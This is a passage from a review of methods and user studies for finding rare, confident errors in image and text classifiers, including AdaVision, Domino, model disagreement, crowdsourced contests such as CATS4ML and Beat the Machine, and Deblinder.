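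The evidence that charts help with scarce patterns is weak. The clearest example is the split screen in the detection task, found by two of the ten chart users and nobody in the other group. If exactly two of the twenty people would have found it with or without charts, both would be in the chart group 24% of the time by chance. Very few people in either group found greyscale errors. Unusual posture is the pattern closest to the man under the pipe, and at most three people found it in the classification task.

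Song and colleagues hypothesize that the timeline helped people find runs of similar images, while the scatterplot helped them find more varied ones. Participants' comments support this. Each chart user spent ten minutes per task with each view, in alternating order, so separate counts for the two views could have tested the hypothesis, but the published counts combine them.

They also write that the scatterplot may have helped people find "corner cases", by which they mean images on which two models disagree. One participant used the term for images on which a model wasn't confident. Such images can show very ordinary scenes, so the remark isn't evidence about finding rare ones. If the classifier finds no worker in a frame shot at dusk and the detector finds one, the frame counts as a corner case even if a third of the footage was shot at dusk.

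Other features of the design make it hard to say how well the results would apply to a real test team. The researcher's help with queries probably made the group without charts more effective, so the charts might have made a bigger difference without it. Some of the captured images may also not be errors, since the researchers valued frames on which a model's score was inconclusive as well. They didn't retrain the models on the images because they thought it would make the sessions too long and couldn't predict how many rounds it would take to show an effect. Instead, they treated variety as a sign that the images would be useful for training. That is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the chart group's 223 images would improve the classifier more than the other group's 70.

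### When two models disagree

Looking for frames where two models disagree may be the most widely useful idea in the study. If one model detects a worker in a frame and another does not, one of them is wrong, and the tester knows this before anyone has labelled the frame. The second model can be very simple. For example, some participants checked the detector against a classifier that predicted only whether a worker was present.

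Disagreement between models can also expose unknown unknowns. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *I Am Going MAD*, collected 168,000 photographs from Flickr and ran eleven image classifiers on them. For each of the 55 pairs of classifiers, they picked 30 photographs on which both answers scored at least 0.8 and were as far apart in meaning as possible. A chihuahua and a watermelon, for example, are further apart than two breeds of dog. Five graduate students then judged the 1,650 photographs. About two-thirds exposed at least one confident error, with one classifier wrong on 53.5% and both wrong on 13.6%. Both were right on the remaining 32.9%, since a photograph can contain two things.

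This method can't find cases where both models give the same wrong answer. Wang and colleagues point to ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 photographs that are especially hard for classifiers. Two of their classifiers gave the same wrong answer on 3,149 of the photographs, or 42%, and a search for disagreement would skip all of them. The problem is worse for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a worker is present, because two wrong answers are always identical.

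Suppose two models each miss the man under the pipe in 60% of his frames. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 48% of those frames and both miss him in 36%. If they miss him in exactly the same frames, they never disagree, and comparing them does not help find him. Such shared errors are more likely if both models learned from footage in which nobody lies down. In Sprite, a researcher had chosen and labelled the training images for the models, so the models may well have shared such gaps. Disagreement is therefore least reliable for finding scenes that are rare in all the models' training data.

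More accurate models may share even more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of results and 42% on another. Pairs of accurate models agreed more often than pairs of weak ones. Vision models may not follow the same pattern, but if they do, comparing two good detectors will become less informative as both improve.

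A tester can compare more than two models. *BMD-45* (2026), which describes a dataset of traffic-camera images, scores each image partly by how much several detectors' object counts differ. It takes the standard deviation of the counts for each type of object and adds these up. If three detectors count 2, 2 and 5 workers, workers add 1.41 to the score. If all three count 2, workers add nothing, even if all three missed the same man. Extra models therefore help only if at least one of them detects him.

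Choosing a second model with different weaknesses probably helps more. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares a camera-based detector with one that uses lidar, which doesn't need daylight. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) compare a detector's internal features with a large general-purpose vision model's embedding of the same image. A mismatch suggests that the detector has missed something. When they used this signal to reject doubtful images in a person-detection test, the share of people detected in the remaining images rose from 64.3% to 84.5%. This approach can work even when the detector has drawn no box and so has no score to inspect.

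Correct labels remove the blind spot on the images that have them. *Differences in Detection* (2026) matches two detectors' boxes to the labelled objects, which separates the errors that only one detector makes from those they share. *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* reports a small trial in which eight students compared four detectors on labelled images, using both a chart that groups detections by which models made them and a standard tool without that chart. All eight could describe a pattern in one model's false detections when they used the chart, but only four could without it. With either tool, every student found three objects that all four detectors got wrong.

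## User studies of retrieval and error-clustering tools

Sprite's users could search only six videos, and only by the models' scores. Other tools let a tester search billions of pictures by describing a scene, or sort a model's mistakes into groups of similar images. In user studies, both kinds of tool helped people find and describe error patterns. There is less evidence that they help with rare scenes, partly because the researchers counted a finding only if it came with at least eight failures or fifteen matching images.

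### How AdaVision learns from failures

After the first text search, AdaVision looks for images that resemble the failures a tester has marked. Gao and colleagues designed these later searches to favour the model's most confident mistakes. AdaVision gives each marked image a weight based on the model's confidence s, which lies between 0 and 1:

weight = 1 + s for a failure, or 1 − s for a pass.

The tool then draws three images at random, with probability proportional to their weights. A failure at 0.9 confidence has a weight of 1.9 and a pass at the same confidence has a weight of 0.1, so the tool is nineteen times as likely to draw the failure, which helps testers find unknown unknowns.

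Next, AdaVision mixes the embeddings of the three images in random proportions to get a single embedding, i. It combines this with the embedding of the phrase, t, to make the new query, q:

q = [sin((1 − λ)α) ÷ sin α] i + [sin(λα) ÷ sin α] t

Here α is the angle between i and t, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The tool searches for images like the three it drew if λ is 0, and for the phrase alone if λ is 1. If the three images all show snow-covered stop signs that the detector missed, a low λ will return mostly snowy signs, and a high λ will return stop signs of all kinds.

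After each round, the tool also trains a small classifier on the tester's marks, which takes less than a second. It uses this classifier to put likely failures at the top of the next batch and likely off-topic images at the bottom.

To help testers find new topics, AdaVision prompts GPT-3, a language model, for ideas such as unexpected places to see a stop sign or conditions that would make one hard to see. It then prompts GPT-3 for more, using these ideas and the topics that have produced the most failures so far. The tester picks which suggestions to explore. Of the 34 people in the user study who tried the suggestions, 24 found them helpful.

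### Forty users, with and without adaptation

All 40 participants had taken a graduate course in machine learning, computer vision or language processing. Sixteen tested ViT-H/14, a leading image classifier at the time, on bananas and brooms. Another sixteen tested Google's commercial object detector on bicycles and stop signs. The other eight tested OFA-Huge, a captioning model, on scenes from kitchens and elementary schools.

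Each participant did two rounds of 15 or 20 minutes, in random order and on different categories. In one round they had the full AdaVision tool. In the other they could still type queries and see the model's output, but the tool didn't learn from their marks or suggest topics.

| | Text search only | Full AdaVision |
|---|---|---|
| Found at least one bug | 16 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Found two or more bugs | 1 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
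| Average difficulty, from 1 to 5 | 4.10 | 3.05 |

People found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool, and the difference was significant in all three tasks. Since everyone used both versions, the result can't be due to one group being more skilled, as it could in the Sprite experiment. But the full version added three features at once, so the study doesn't show how much each one helped. Gao and colleagues tested the adaptive search separately on twelve broad topics. Once it had a few failures to work from, it found more failures in 100 images than text search did.

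The bugs included the detector missing stop signs and bicycles partly covered by snow. The classifier tended to label a banana on a kitchen counter as "microwave" and a witch's hat as "cauldron", even when the picture contained no microwave or cauldron.

For these counts, a bug was a topic with at least ten failures, or eight for the detector. Participants had to move on to another topic when they reached that number, so they could not collect a large number of failures from one topic. But the rule does not account for how many images the model got right, and it excludes very rare scenes. If the pool held only five pictures of a man lying under a pipe, that topic would not count as a bug even if the model failed on all five.

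### Failure rates on new images

A topic that produced ten failures during a session might not be a real weakness, so Gao and colleagues checked 30 topics on new images, five for each of six objects, including brooms, candles and lemons. For each topic, they searched the pool again and labelled the first 50 matching images that users had not already seen. They did the same for descriptions from Domino, software that groups a model's errors on a labelled test set and captions each group. They tried two ways of writing the captions.

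| Images retrieved with | ViT-H/14 failure rate | ResNet-50 failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| A generic query, such as "a photo of a broom" | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, captions from filled-in templates | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, captions from OFA | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision topics | 28.5% | 56.9% |

The AdaVision users had tested only ViT-H/14, but ResNet-50, an older and weaker classifier, failed on more than half of the images for their topics. Searching for one model's weaknesses can therefore reveal weaknesses in another model.

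The two columns also suggest that generic images become less informative as models improve. ViT-H/14's failure rate was a twelfth of ResNet-50's on generic images, but half of ResNet-50's on the AdaVision topics. The contrast would probably be smaller if the topics had been chosen without reference to either model, since users picked these because ViT-H/14 failed on them.

AdaVision had an advantage in this comparison because the test images came from LAION-5B, the same pool its users had searched. But ViT-H/14 also failed on 23% of images from a Google image search for these topics, so the weaknesses weren't limited to LAION-5B.

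The failures were also useful for training. Gao and colleagues retrained ViT-H/14 on 20 images from each of the 30 topics. Its accuracy on other images of those topics rose from 72.6% to 91.2%. Its overall accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test for such classifiers, stayed at 88.4%. Retraining on the same number of generic pictures raised accuracy on the topics to 82.5%, so adding new pictures of any kind could account for about half the gain.

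The 30 topics were far from a complete list of weaknesses. Gao and colleagues found twelve more topics for the same six objects, including curling brooms on ice and lace sandals. Before retraining, ViT-H/14 failed on 39% of the images in these new topics, a higher rate than on the original 30.

### Searching beyond the test set

ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images of each category. If one broom picture in a thousand shows a witch in flight, the 50 broom pictures have a 5% chance of including one. LAION-5B is so large that a scene found in one image in ten million appears about 500 times, and a tester can find it directly by searching for the right phrase.

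However, the tester no longer knows how much each failure matters. The 30 topics included "lemon clipart" and "flip flop door wreath", which will probably never appear in front of a supermarket's checkout camera. Testers can mark unrealistic images as off-topic, but the failure rate on realistic images doesn't show how often such images will come up in use.

The study also doesn't show whether AdaVision is especially good at finding rare failures, because nobody measured how common each of its topics was in the pool or elsewhere. Some topics, such as "broom in closet" and "cooking with lemon", are everyday scenes, while others, such as "candle by window in snowstorm", are more unusual.

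The search can also fail because CLIP, the model that matches phrases to images, gets worse as descriptions become more complicated, particularly when they depend on how objects relate to each other. For example, it may return much the same pictures for "a man under a pipe" and "a pipe under a man", which contain the same words. Johnson and colleagues suspected a similar problem when they searched photos of giraffes for ones that also showed zebras. They thought CLIP might simply return the most giraffe-like giraffes. LAION-5B is also a poor source of medical scans and satellite images, so testers in those fields would need another pool of images.

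The tool is also limited because it steers towards known failures, a process Gao and colleagues compare to hill climbing. Suppose a detector misses stop signs in snow and also misses those held by school crossing guards. Once the tester has marked a few snowy failures, the tool will retrieve more snowy images, and the crossing guards may never appear. GPT-3 or the tester might suggest them, but nothing in the adaptive search leads towards them. The search also can't help with a failure that has no near neighbours, such as the man under the pipe in a building firm's own footage.

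### Grouping errors automatically

Error clustering, also called slice discovery, searches a labelled test set for groups of similar images on which the model makes many errors. The software shows these groups to the tester, who tries to describe what the images in each group have in common. The tester doesn't have to think of a scene first.

Domino gives every image a CLIP embedding and forms groups using the embedding, the model's prediction and the correct label together. It then returns the groups in which predictions and labels differ most. Another method, PlaneSpot, uses the tested model's own internal representation of each image, along with the model's confidence. It ranks groups by

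error rate × number of errors.

This ranking favours common conditions. In the earlier invented example, the model fails on 150 of the 1,000 low-light images and on three of the five images of the man under the pipe. Multiplying the failure rate by the number of failures gives low light a score of 0.15 × 150 = 22.5 and the man a score of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. Even if PlaneSpot separated the two conditions perfectly, it would rank low light well above the man.

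Domino's ranking should favour a group made up of his images, because the model fails on most of them. But Domino would first have to form that group, and five images are probably too few. In their comparison, Gao and colleagues had Domino form 25 candidate groups per category and keep the best five. If it split 10,000 images into 25 groups, each would contain 400 on average.

### Do the groups lead people to correct hypotheses?

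Johnson and colleagues used a small model that recognised objects in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They asked 15 computer-science students to describe groups of images from Domino, PlaneSpot and a control method that picked the model's errors at random. Each method supplied 20 groups, four for each of five objects: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For every group, three students each looked at 20 images and wrote a failure hypothesis, for a total of 180 hypotheses.

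The researchers then checked each hypothesis against images that fit it, using the 20-point gap in accuracy described in the first section. They required at least 15 such images and found enough for 136 hypotheses. These hypotheses were correct 35% of the time when students had seen random errors, 49% when they had seen PlaneSpot's groups and 73% when they had seen Domino's. Only Domino did significantly better than random errors.

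The percentages depend heavily on how the researchers chose the images for the check, although the order of the three methods doesn't.

| Way of checking | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Compare with every image of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% |
| Search for what sets the described images apart | 48% | 67% | 89% |

The main method compared the described images with the 100 images that best matched a phrase such as "a photo of broccoli". Those tend to be clear, easy pictures, and the model recognised 88% of the broccoli in them but only 58% in the whole test set. Using every image for the comparison lowered the baseline accuracy, so fewer hypotheses showed a 20-point gap. For the last row, the researchers searched for images that fit the full description better than the object's name alone. This found more suitable images, but they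 were also harder for the model.

Hypotheses about rare scenes would end up among the 44 without enough matching images. A student could describe the man under the pipe perfectly, but if the test set had only five pictures of him, the hypothesis would drop out of the results. Not all 44 were about rare scenes, though. The search behind the last row left only 20 hypotheses untestable, so in many cases the first search must have missed images that were in the test set.

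The paper's counts imply that 9 of the 60 hypotheses from the control, random errors, were untestable, compared with 16 from PlaneSpot and 17 from Domino. (These add up to 42, two short of the stated total.) Even if all of Domino's untestable hypotheses were wrong and all those from random errors were right, Domino would still have the higher success rate, at about 52% compared with 45%. Under the same assumptions, PlaneSpot would fall behind random errors, at 36%.

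### Groups that look convincing

Students found the clustered groups easier to describe than random errors. On average, they said their description fit about 13 of the 20 images in a group from Domino or PlaneSpot, and about 9 of 20 random errors. But hypotheses were no more likely to be correct when the description fit well. Those whose description fit at least 15 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all testable hypotheses from the two tools.

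Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the tools look for errors. Suppose a model recognises most giraffes that stand near zebras but misses a few. The software may group those few together, and users may then conclude that the model fails on giraffes near zebras. That is true of every image in the group but not of most images of giraffes near zebras.

The students also often described the same group differently. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, and for 30% all three descriptions differed. Two annotators judged which descriptions meant the same thing, and the researchers counted a pair as equivalent if either annotator did, so a stricter rule would have shown more disagreement.

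Three people who look at the same group of images may suggest three different weaknesses, and more than one could be real. A test team could benefit from this disagreement by checking every description on new images.

The instructions, however, discouraged students from describing rare scenes. Students had to write a single description that fit as many of the 20 images as possible, preferably at least five, and ignore anything very unusual that appeared in only one image.

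### Why Domino did well in one study and badly in the other

With Domino's groups, the students in the study by Johnson and colleagues wrote correct hypotheses 73% of the time. Yet Gao and colleagues found that ViT-H/14 failed on less than 9% of new images that fit Domino's descriptions, which is below its 11.5% error rate on ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same objects. (ImageNet's rate is somewhat inflated, because it can count an answer as wrong when it names another object that is really in the picture.)

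A difference in scoring doesn't explain this. Domino's template captions had a failure rate about 7 points above that of a generic query, well short of the 20 points that Johnson's students needed. AdaVision's topics had a failure rate 27 points above that of a generic query.

One likely reason is that software wrote the descriptions in the first comparison and people wrote them in the second. About 62% of the template captions and 33% of those from OFA were nonsense, such as "A photo of skiing at sandal", or didn't mention the right object. The failure rates exclude these captions, but even sensible ones could miss the cause of the errors. For example, ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of new images that fit the caption "A woman sitting on a chair holding a broom". Johnson's students could see which images the model had got wrong and think about why.

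Domino also had far fewer errors to group in the AdaVision study than in the other study. An error rate of 11.5% on 50 images gives about six errors per object, from which Domino had to form five groups. At its usual setting, it returned groups that contained no errors, so Gao and colleagues made it give more weight to errors. In the other study, the model missed between 17% and 42% of the examples of each object in a much larger test set.

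More errors alone might not have made Domino's captions useful. ResNet-50 made about twice as many errors as ViT-H/14, and the failure rates for the captions were still only 5 to 10 points above those for a generic query. The test of the students' hypotheses was also easier in one respect, because it used images from the same collection that Domino had grouped. Neither study had people and software describe the same groups, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed. But Domino seems to be most useful when a model still makes many mistakes and a person writes the descriptions.

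### Recognising a scene instead of recalling it

People can recognise many things they would never have thought to search for. In *AnchorViz*, Chen, Suh and colleagues (2018) argue that nobody can list every concept a classifier needs to know, and that rare concepts are especially hard to recall. Their tool worked with a text classifier that separated web pages about home cooking from all others, and it showed each page as a dot inside a circle.

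Users could drag an example, such as a restaurant menu, to the edge of the circle, where it became an "anchor". Pages with similar wording then moved towards it. If the classifier had labelled a page near the menu as cooking, that page would stand out by its colour. In a similar example from the paper, a food blogger opens such pages and finds that they advertise catering, a category the blogger hadn't considered.

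Sixteen people used AnchorViz for 20 minutes each and found an average of 41 errors. For all but one of them, errors made up a larger share of the pages they picked than of those picked by several automatic sampling methods. The tool was especially useful for finding "feature blindness" errors, which persist even after the page is added to the training data because the classifier cannot represent what distinguishes it. These errors made up 24% of the pool but only 9% of the pages chosen because the classifier had low confidence in them.

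The comparison probably overstates how well the human searchers did, because they could read a page before deciding to pick it. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the anchors, since no group searched without them. Errors weren't rare in this pool. The classifier got 25.5% of the unlabelled pages wrong after the researchers removed 25 of its 37 features to create gaps in what it could learn.

The pool included material on insect recipes, but no page in the test set mentioned them, so finding and fixing the classifier's weakness on this rare topic would not have improved the test score. When Chen and colleagues retrained the classifier on each person's finds, only three of the sixteen sets improved test accuracy more than randomly chosen pages did.

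*VibE* (Yuan, Walker and colleagues, 2025) combines image clustering, text search and a newer language model, GPT-4. Within each group of similar images, GPT-4 reads captions of the ten on which the vision model did worst and the ten on which it did best, then lists concepts that seem more common among the worst. The tester can search the whole dataset for one of these concepts and compare the vision model's scores on the matching images with its scores overall. This check matters because almost any two sets of ten images will differ in some way.

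Six engineers tried the tool. One was testing a model that reconstructs faces and opened the group of images with the most severe errors. Most of them showed the same woman in headscarves of different colours, so the errors might have been specific to her. The engineer then searched all the images for "headscarf, hat" and found that the model did significantly worse on the matching images as well.

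Another engineer looked into a group of 109 photographs with poor object detection. Of these, 77 matched the phrase "fruit in market", and detection was no worse than average on the rest. The cause was inconsistent labeling, with some labels putting a box around a single banana and others around a whole display. A third engineer found unusual pictures of crab sticks that had been hard to find because they had no label. This is the closest the study comes to showing that VibE helps with rare cases, but it is only an anecdote. Yuan and colleagues didn't count failures or compare VibE with another tool.

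They also found that the text search handles numbers and negation poorly. A search for "worker without a hard hat" might therefore return workers who are wearing one, which would be a serious problem on a building site.

The models tested in these studies are now old, and newer ones make different mistakes. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) compared OFA and other early captioning models with newer ones built on large language models. The early models failed to detect objects much more often in pictures of complex social behaviour than in COCO's everyday scenes. The newer ones detected the objects accurately in most cases. The eight people who tested OFA-Huge with AdaVision would probably find far fewer failures in a current model. Error clustering would also have fewer errors to group, as happened when Gao and colleagues applied Domino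 to ViT-H/14.

### Where developers look first

Developers may not look for rare failures at all. In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) asked 18 practitioners to decide whether an imaginary model was ready for use. The model told blind people what kind of room they were in. Participants saw sample images, the model's accuracy and a confusion matrix (a table of how often the model mistakes each class for another).

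Most participants started with the failures that had the highest rates, often by looking for the most error-prone class in the confusion matrix. Rare scenes are hard to find this way because their few errors are mixed in with all the others for the same class. Two experienced participants started with rare failures instead. One said, "I look at the rarest events, where the most information lies." They thought that rare errors showed which inputs were difficult for the model, and that fixing them might fix common errors too.

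Another experienced participant was happy to accept a mistake on an unusual bathroom, reasoning that only one in a million looked like it. That makes sense if the goal is average accuracy, but a blind person who owned that bathroom would run into the error every day.

Balayn and colleagues asked 18 people what they would do in an invented case. The model had learned from bright, professional photographs on the web, but its users would take pictures of ordinary rooms. Only six participants considered unknown unknowns, and just two worried about this kind of change in the images. Participants rarely used tools from research, such as Deblinder, which collects people's explanations of errors, and only three tested their hypotheses before trying to fix the model. Because the case was invented, they might be more careful with a real product.

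The seven engineers whom Yuan and colleagues interviewed about their work before building VibE seldom checked their hypotheses about model failures, and usually went straight to changing the model or the data. Checking took a lot of effort. One engineer described spending an hour or two manually picking out images with a particular facial feature. A quick text search could lead engineers to check much more often, even if it sometimes returned the wrong pictures.

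For *fAIlureNotes* (2023), Moore, Liao and Subramonyam interviewed ten designers, researchers and product managers who worked on AI products. The participants rarely searched for failures before release because it took time and technical knowledge. Several released a first version quickly and relied on complaints and error logs to improve it. When asked to find pictures that would make an object detector fail, they tried between three and ten each. If a failure affects one image in a hundred, ten random images have about a 10% chance of revealing it. The participants chose their pictures deliberately (one idea was a sketch of a tomato), so their odds were probably better, but only for the kinds of failure they could imagine.

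## Crowds asked to find or explain errors

A crowd can try thousands of inputs, while one person thinks of only a handful, and its members will imagine different failures. But people paid to find errors tend to look for the kind that earns money fastest, which is usually a common one.

The clearest example involves text classifiers rather than vision models. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) paid people to find web pages that a classifier would get wrong. They tested one classifier for hate speech and one for adult content. Advertisers use such classifiers to keep their ads off these pages.

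Hate speech appears on fewer than one web page in a thousand. Attenberg and colleagues consider a classifier that correctly labels 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones. Someone checking random pages would have to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page that the classifier missed. Along the way, they would find about 1,000 harmless pages flagged as hateful, an error the advertiser cares less about.

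### How the rules changed what players found

The players came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first version of the game, they submitted web addresses and earned one cent for every five, plus up to 50 cents for each page the classifier got wrong. Trusted reviewers decided what each page really contained. This took a few minutes to a few hours, so players couldn't tell whether they were doing well.

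The second version showed players the classifier's answer immediately and let them decide whether to submit the page. They soon discovered that harmless pages flagged as hate speech were much easier to find than hateful pages the classifier had missed, and they submitted mostly the harmless ones. Some also cheated by entering random pages and insisting that the classifier was wrong.

Attenberg and colleagues then split the game into two tasks. In one, players looked only for offensive pages that the classifier passed as harmless. In the other, they looked only for harmless pages that it flagged as offensive. Players on the first task could no longer earn anything for finding wrongly flagged pages, which were the plentiful kind of error.

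The last change tied pay to the classifier's confidence. Players earned the full 50 cents for a page that the classifier mislabelled with close to 100% confidence, and less if its confidence was 75%. They also got a small bonus for a page that the classifier labelled correctly but with little confidence.

For comparison, student interns checked a stratified sample with equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence scores. This is a tougher benchmark than a random sample because it includes more pages whose classification is uncertain. The students found errors in 16% of the adult-content sample and 9% of the hate-speech sample, compared with just over 25% and 27% among the players' submissions.

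These percentages don't show that players needed less effort than the students. Players saw the classifier's answer before submitting, so they may have tried and discarded many pages for each one they entered, whereas every page the students checked counted toward their percentage.

The severity of the errors is stronger evidence. A quarter of the players' errors, or roughly one submission in fifteen, were pages that the classifier had classified as harmless with 100% confidence. Most of the students' errors were near misses. Sampling only low-confidence pages would have given the students a higher error rate but no unknown unknowns.

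The errors that players found also had a lot in common. When Attenberg and colleagues trained a new classifier on some of them, it could fairly accurately sort the rest into missed offensive pages and wrongly flagged harmless ones. They concluded that players had found whole areas where the original classifier failed, rather than isolated errors. Some of the similarity may come from how players searched, though, since someone who has just earned 50 cents for one page has a good reason to look for another like it. The new classifier did badly on the errors from the stratified sample, and a classifier trained on those errors did badly on the ones players found. The two methods therefore seem to find different errors, and a test team could use both.

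### Paying for rarity

None of these rules rewarded players for finding something rare. Attenberg and colleagues mention that real hate speech includes hatred of dwarves and of data miners, both much less common than racial hatred. A player would earn the same 50 cents for any hate-speech page that the model confidently missed, whatever its target, and racist pages would be the easiest to find.

A company that wanted rare errors could pay more for the first example of a new kind than for the tenth. Reviewers would then have to decide which errors were of the same kind, and players would argue with them. Running a separate task for each kind would be simpler, but somebody would have to list the kinds in advance. Scaling pay to the detector's confidence also wouldn't work for the man under the pipe if the detector draws no box around him, because there would be no score to use.

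Players can also be told where to look. Vandenhof (2019), in *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, used software to derive simple rules that approximate a model's confident predictions. Workers saw one rule at a time and had to think of a counterexample. For the model that learned from black dogs and pale cats, the rule might be "white animals are cats", and most people could think of a white dog in seconds. In tests on three datasets, this method found unknown unknowns more efficiently than the best earlier one. It might even help with the man under the pipe, if the software produced a rule such as "frames with nobody upright contain no workers".

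### CATS4ML: a contest with photographs

Few people can supply a photograph of an odd scene on request, though most can find a web page. Google's CATS4ML (Crowdsourcing Adverse Test Sets for Machine Learning) challenge avoided this problem by asking contestants to search Open Images, an existing public set of about nine million photographs, for pictures that people can interpret reliably but that models confidently get wrong (Aroyo and Paritosh, *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*, 2021).

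The organisers picked 1.3 million of the images and 24 labels, such as "muffin", "athlete" and "funeral". Contestants scored when human raters disagreed with the average answer of several models. One picture could score twice. If the models labelled a bagel as a doughnut, the picture counted as both a false doughnut and a missed bagel.

Android Police's *Machine learning faces its toughest challenge yet* (2021), a news story about the contest, divides unknown unknowns into three types. "Rare" ones show things so obscure that the model may not have trained on them, such as particular dog breeds. "Tricky" ones have a confusing angle or framing, but a person can work them out from context. The third type is both rare and tricky, such as a racing car seen from an unusual angle through the shimmer of a hot track. A tricky picture contains enough information for a person to give a sure answer,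 so it isn't necessarily hard in the sense used so far.

In *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024) analysed the ten entrants' 13,683 valid submissions, each an image with a label. More than a fifth were duplicates, leaving 10,668 unique submissions.

The contest was designed to find unusual failures, but contestants could choose which labels to work on, and 26% of the unique submissions were for "bird". Six of the 23 labels in the analysis accounted for 69% of the total, while "nurse" had only 45 submissions. Parrish and colleagues suggest that birds were popular because the collection contained many of them, their pictures were easy to browse, and contestants knew the many ways a bird can appear.

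The instructions may also have shaped what people found. *CATS4ML* (2021), a set of slides by Aroyo, Paritosh and colleagues, told contestants to search the collection for a label such as "muffin" and look for results that weren't muffins. This method can find images wrongly labelled "muffin", but not muffins that never got the label. Players in the second version of Beat the Machine similarly looked for errors among the pages that the classifier had flagged. Of the 447 "muffin" submissions to CATS4ML on which raters clearly agreed, 428 contained no muffin. But almost all the "bird" submissions on which raters clearly agreed did contain a bird, so contestants must have searched in other ways as well.

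### How many were real errors?

Parrish and colleagues had up to 33 people judge each submission and called it clear if at least 66% of them agreed on whether the label applied. By this standard, 38.5% of the submissions were ambiguous, including just over half of those for "bird". Raters disagreed about paintings of birds, a team's bird mascot and a whole roast chicken, so a model's answer on these images can't be clearly wrong.

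The researchers ran six image classifiers on the 6,564 clear submissions. At least one classifier was wrong on 72.8% of them, and all six were wrong on 710, or 10.8%. The clear submissions that fooled at least one classifier made up about 45% of all submissions, including the ambiguous ones. All six classifiers were variants of the same basic design, so the 710 pictures might be easier for a different kind of model.

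Raters also chose reasons for the errors. The table shows how often at least a quarter of the raters chose each of the three main reasons.

| Reason for the error | All 4,671 clear errors rated | The 710 that fooled all six models |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected or atypical depiction | 38% | 33% |
| Misleading background | 28% | 30% |
| Looks like something else | 23% | 55% |

Across all the errors, atypical depictions were a more common reason than visual similarity, such as a bat that looks like a bird. Parrish and colleagues write that visual similarity was the most frequent reason, but that is true only of the 710 hardest pictures.

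None of these reasons measures rarity. A bat may look like a bird even in an ordinary photograph, and raters judged whether a picture was "atypical" by impression, without counting similar ones in the collection. Paritosh (2021), in *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification*, calls the contest's test set a "black-swan" benchmark, a name that suggests rare and surprising events. But the published results don't break down how many errors were rare, tricky or both, so they can't show whether contestants were good at finding rare ones.

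### Comparing captions with model features

People can help to locate errors without looking for them. In *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, Han, Dong and Demartini (2021) used captions that five people had already written for each picture in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They trained a classifier on about 1,000 pictures of zebras, birds and trains, then tested it on pictures that also included airplanes, giraffes and clocks. The classifier had no label for airplanes, so it had to assign them a wrong one, and it labeled one airplane "bird" with a confidence of 0.999.

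For each test picture, their method compares two ranked lists of the other pictures. One is ordered by similarity of captions and the other by similarity of features, the numbers that the classifier works from. For a picture of an airplane, the top of the caption list might be mostly other airplanes, while the top of the feature list is birds against a blue sky. If the tops of the two lists share few pictures, the classifier's answer is suspect. The method considers only answers with a confidence of at least 0.65, because it is looking for unknown unknowns.

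In each round, Han and colleagues took the 100 most suspect pictures, added them to the training data with labels taken from their captions, and retrained the classifier. Its accuracy rose from 46% to 82% by the tenth round. Its confidence in its wrong answers about airplanes, giraffes and clocks also dropped significantly within the first few rounds. A tester can then find many of the remaining errors by sorting the classifier's answers by confidence.

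However, the experiment provides little evidence about searching for infrequent scenes. Airplanes, giraffes and clocks were absent from the training data, but they made up 51% of the test pictures in the first round. Of the first 100 pictures the method picked, 55 showed one of them. A random pick of 100 would include at least that many about a quarter of the time. The method's real advantage may be larger, because the missing classes probably made up less than 51% of the high-confidence answers it could choose from. Han and colleagues report that two earlier methods, one of them by Lakkaraju and colleagues, found fewer errors.

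Cost would also be a problem for rare scenes. The man under the pipe appears in about five of 10,000 images. A building firm that had to pay for five captions per image would need 50,000 captions to cover the whole pool, and about 25 of them would describe him. Several people would already have seen him while writing those captions, and a search of the captions for "pipe" would find him without any comparison of features. The method makes more sense for a collection that already has captions.

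### Asking people why a model failed

Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues point out in *What Should You Know?* that most work on unknown unknowns uses people to gather difficult images and pays less attention to describing the errors. The tool Deblinder addresses this second task by giving developers crowd-written explanations of errors.

In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) tested Deblinder with a model that detects eyeglasses in portraits. The model was trained on more than 160,000 celebrity portraits and was over 99% accurate. Workers on Mechanical Turk each looked at three portraits that the model had got wrong and wrote a sentence or so on why they thought it had failed. One worker blamed rimless, reflective glasses. The workers earned a dollar for about five minutes' work and produced 163 reports.

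The researchers already had labelled portraits and knew which ones the model had got wrong. These workers didn't search for errors, so they could only explain failures that were already in the test images.

Deblinder extracts key phrases from the reports and places similar ones close together on a map, so "helmet" appears near "hat". More frequent phrases appear larger and darker. Clicking a phrase shows the reports that contain it and the portraits they describe.

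Ten developers, eight of them doctoral students, used the tool in sessions of up to an hour. Cabrera and colleagues asked each for two or three failure hypotheses and then merged the similar ones.

| Suspected cause of the error | Developers who named it |
|---|---|
| Thin, clear or missing rims | 7 |
| Dark or tinted lenses | 5 |
| Eyes hidden | 4 |
| Poor image quality | 2 |
| Person looking sideways | 2 |
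| Eyebrows confused with frames | 1 |
| Shadow over the eyes | 1 |
| Glasses in an odd position | 1 |

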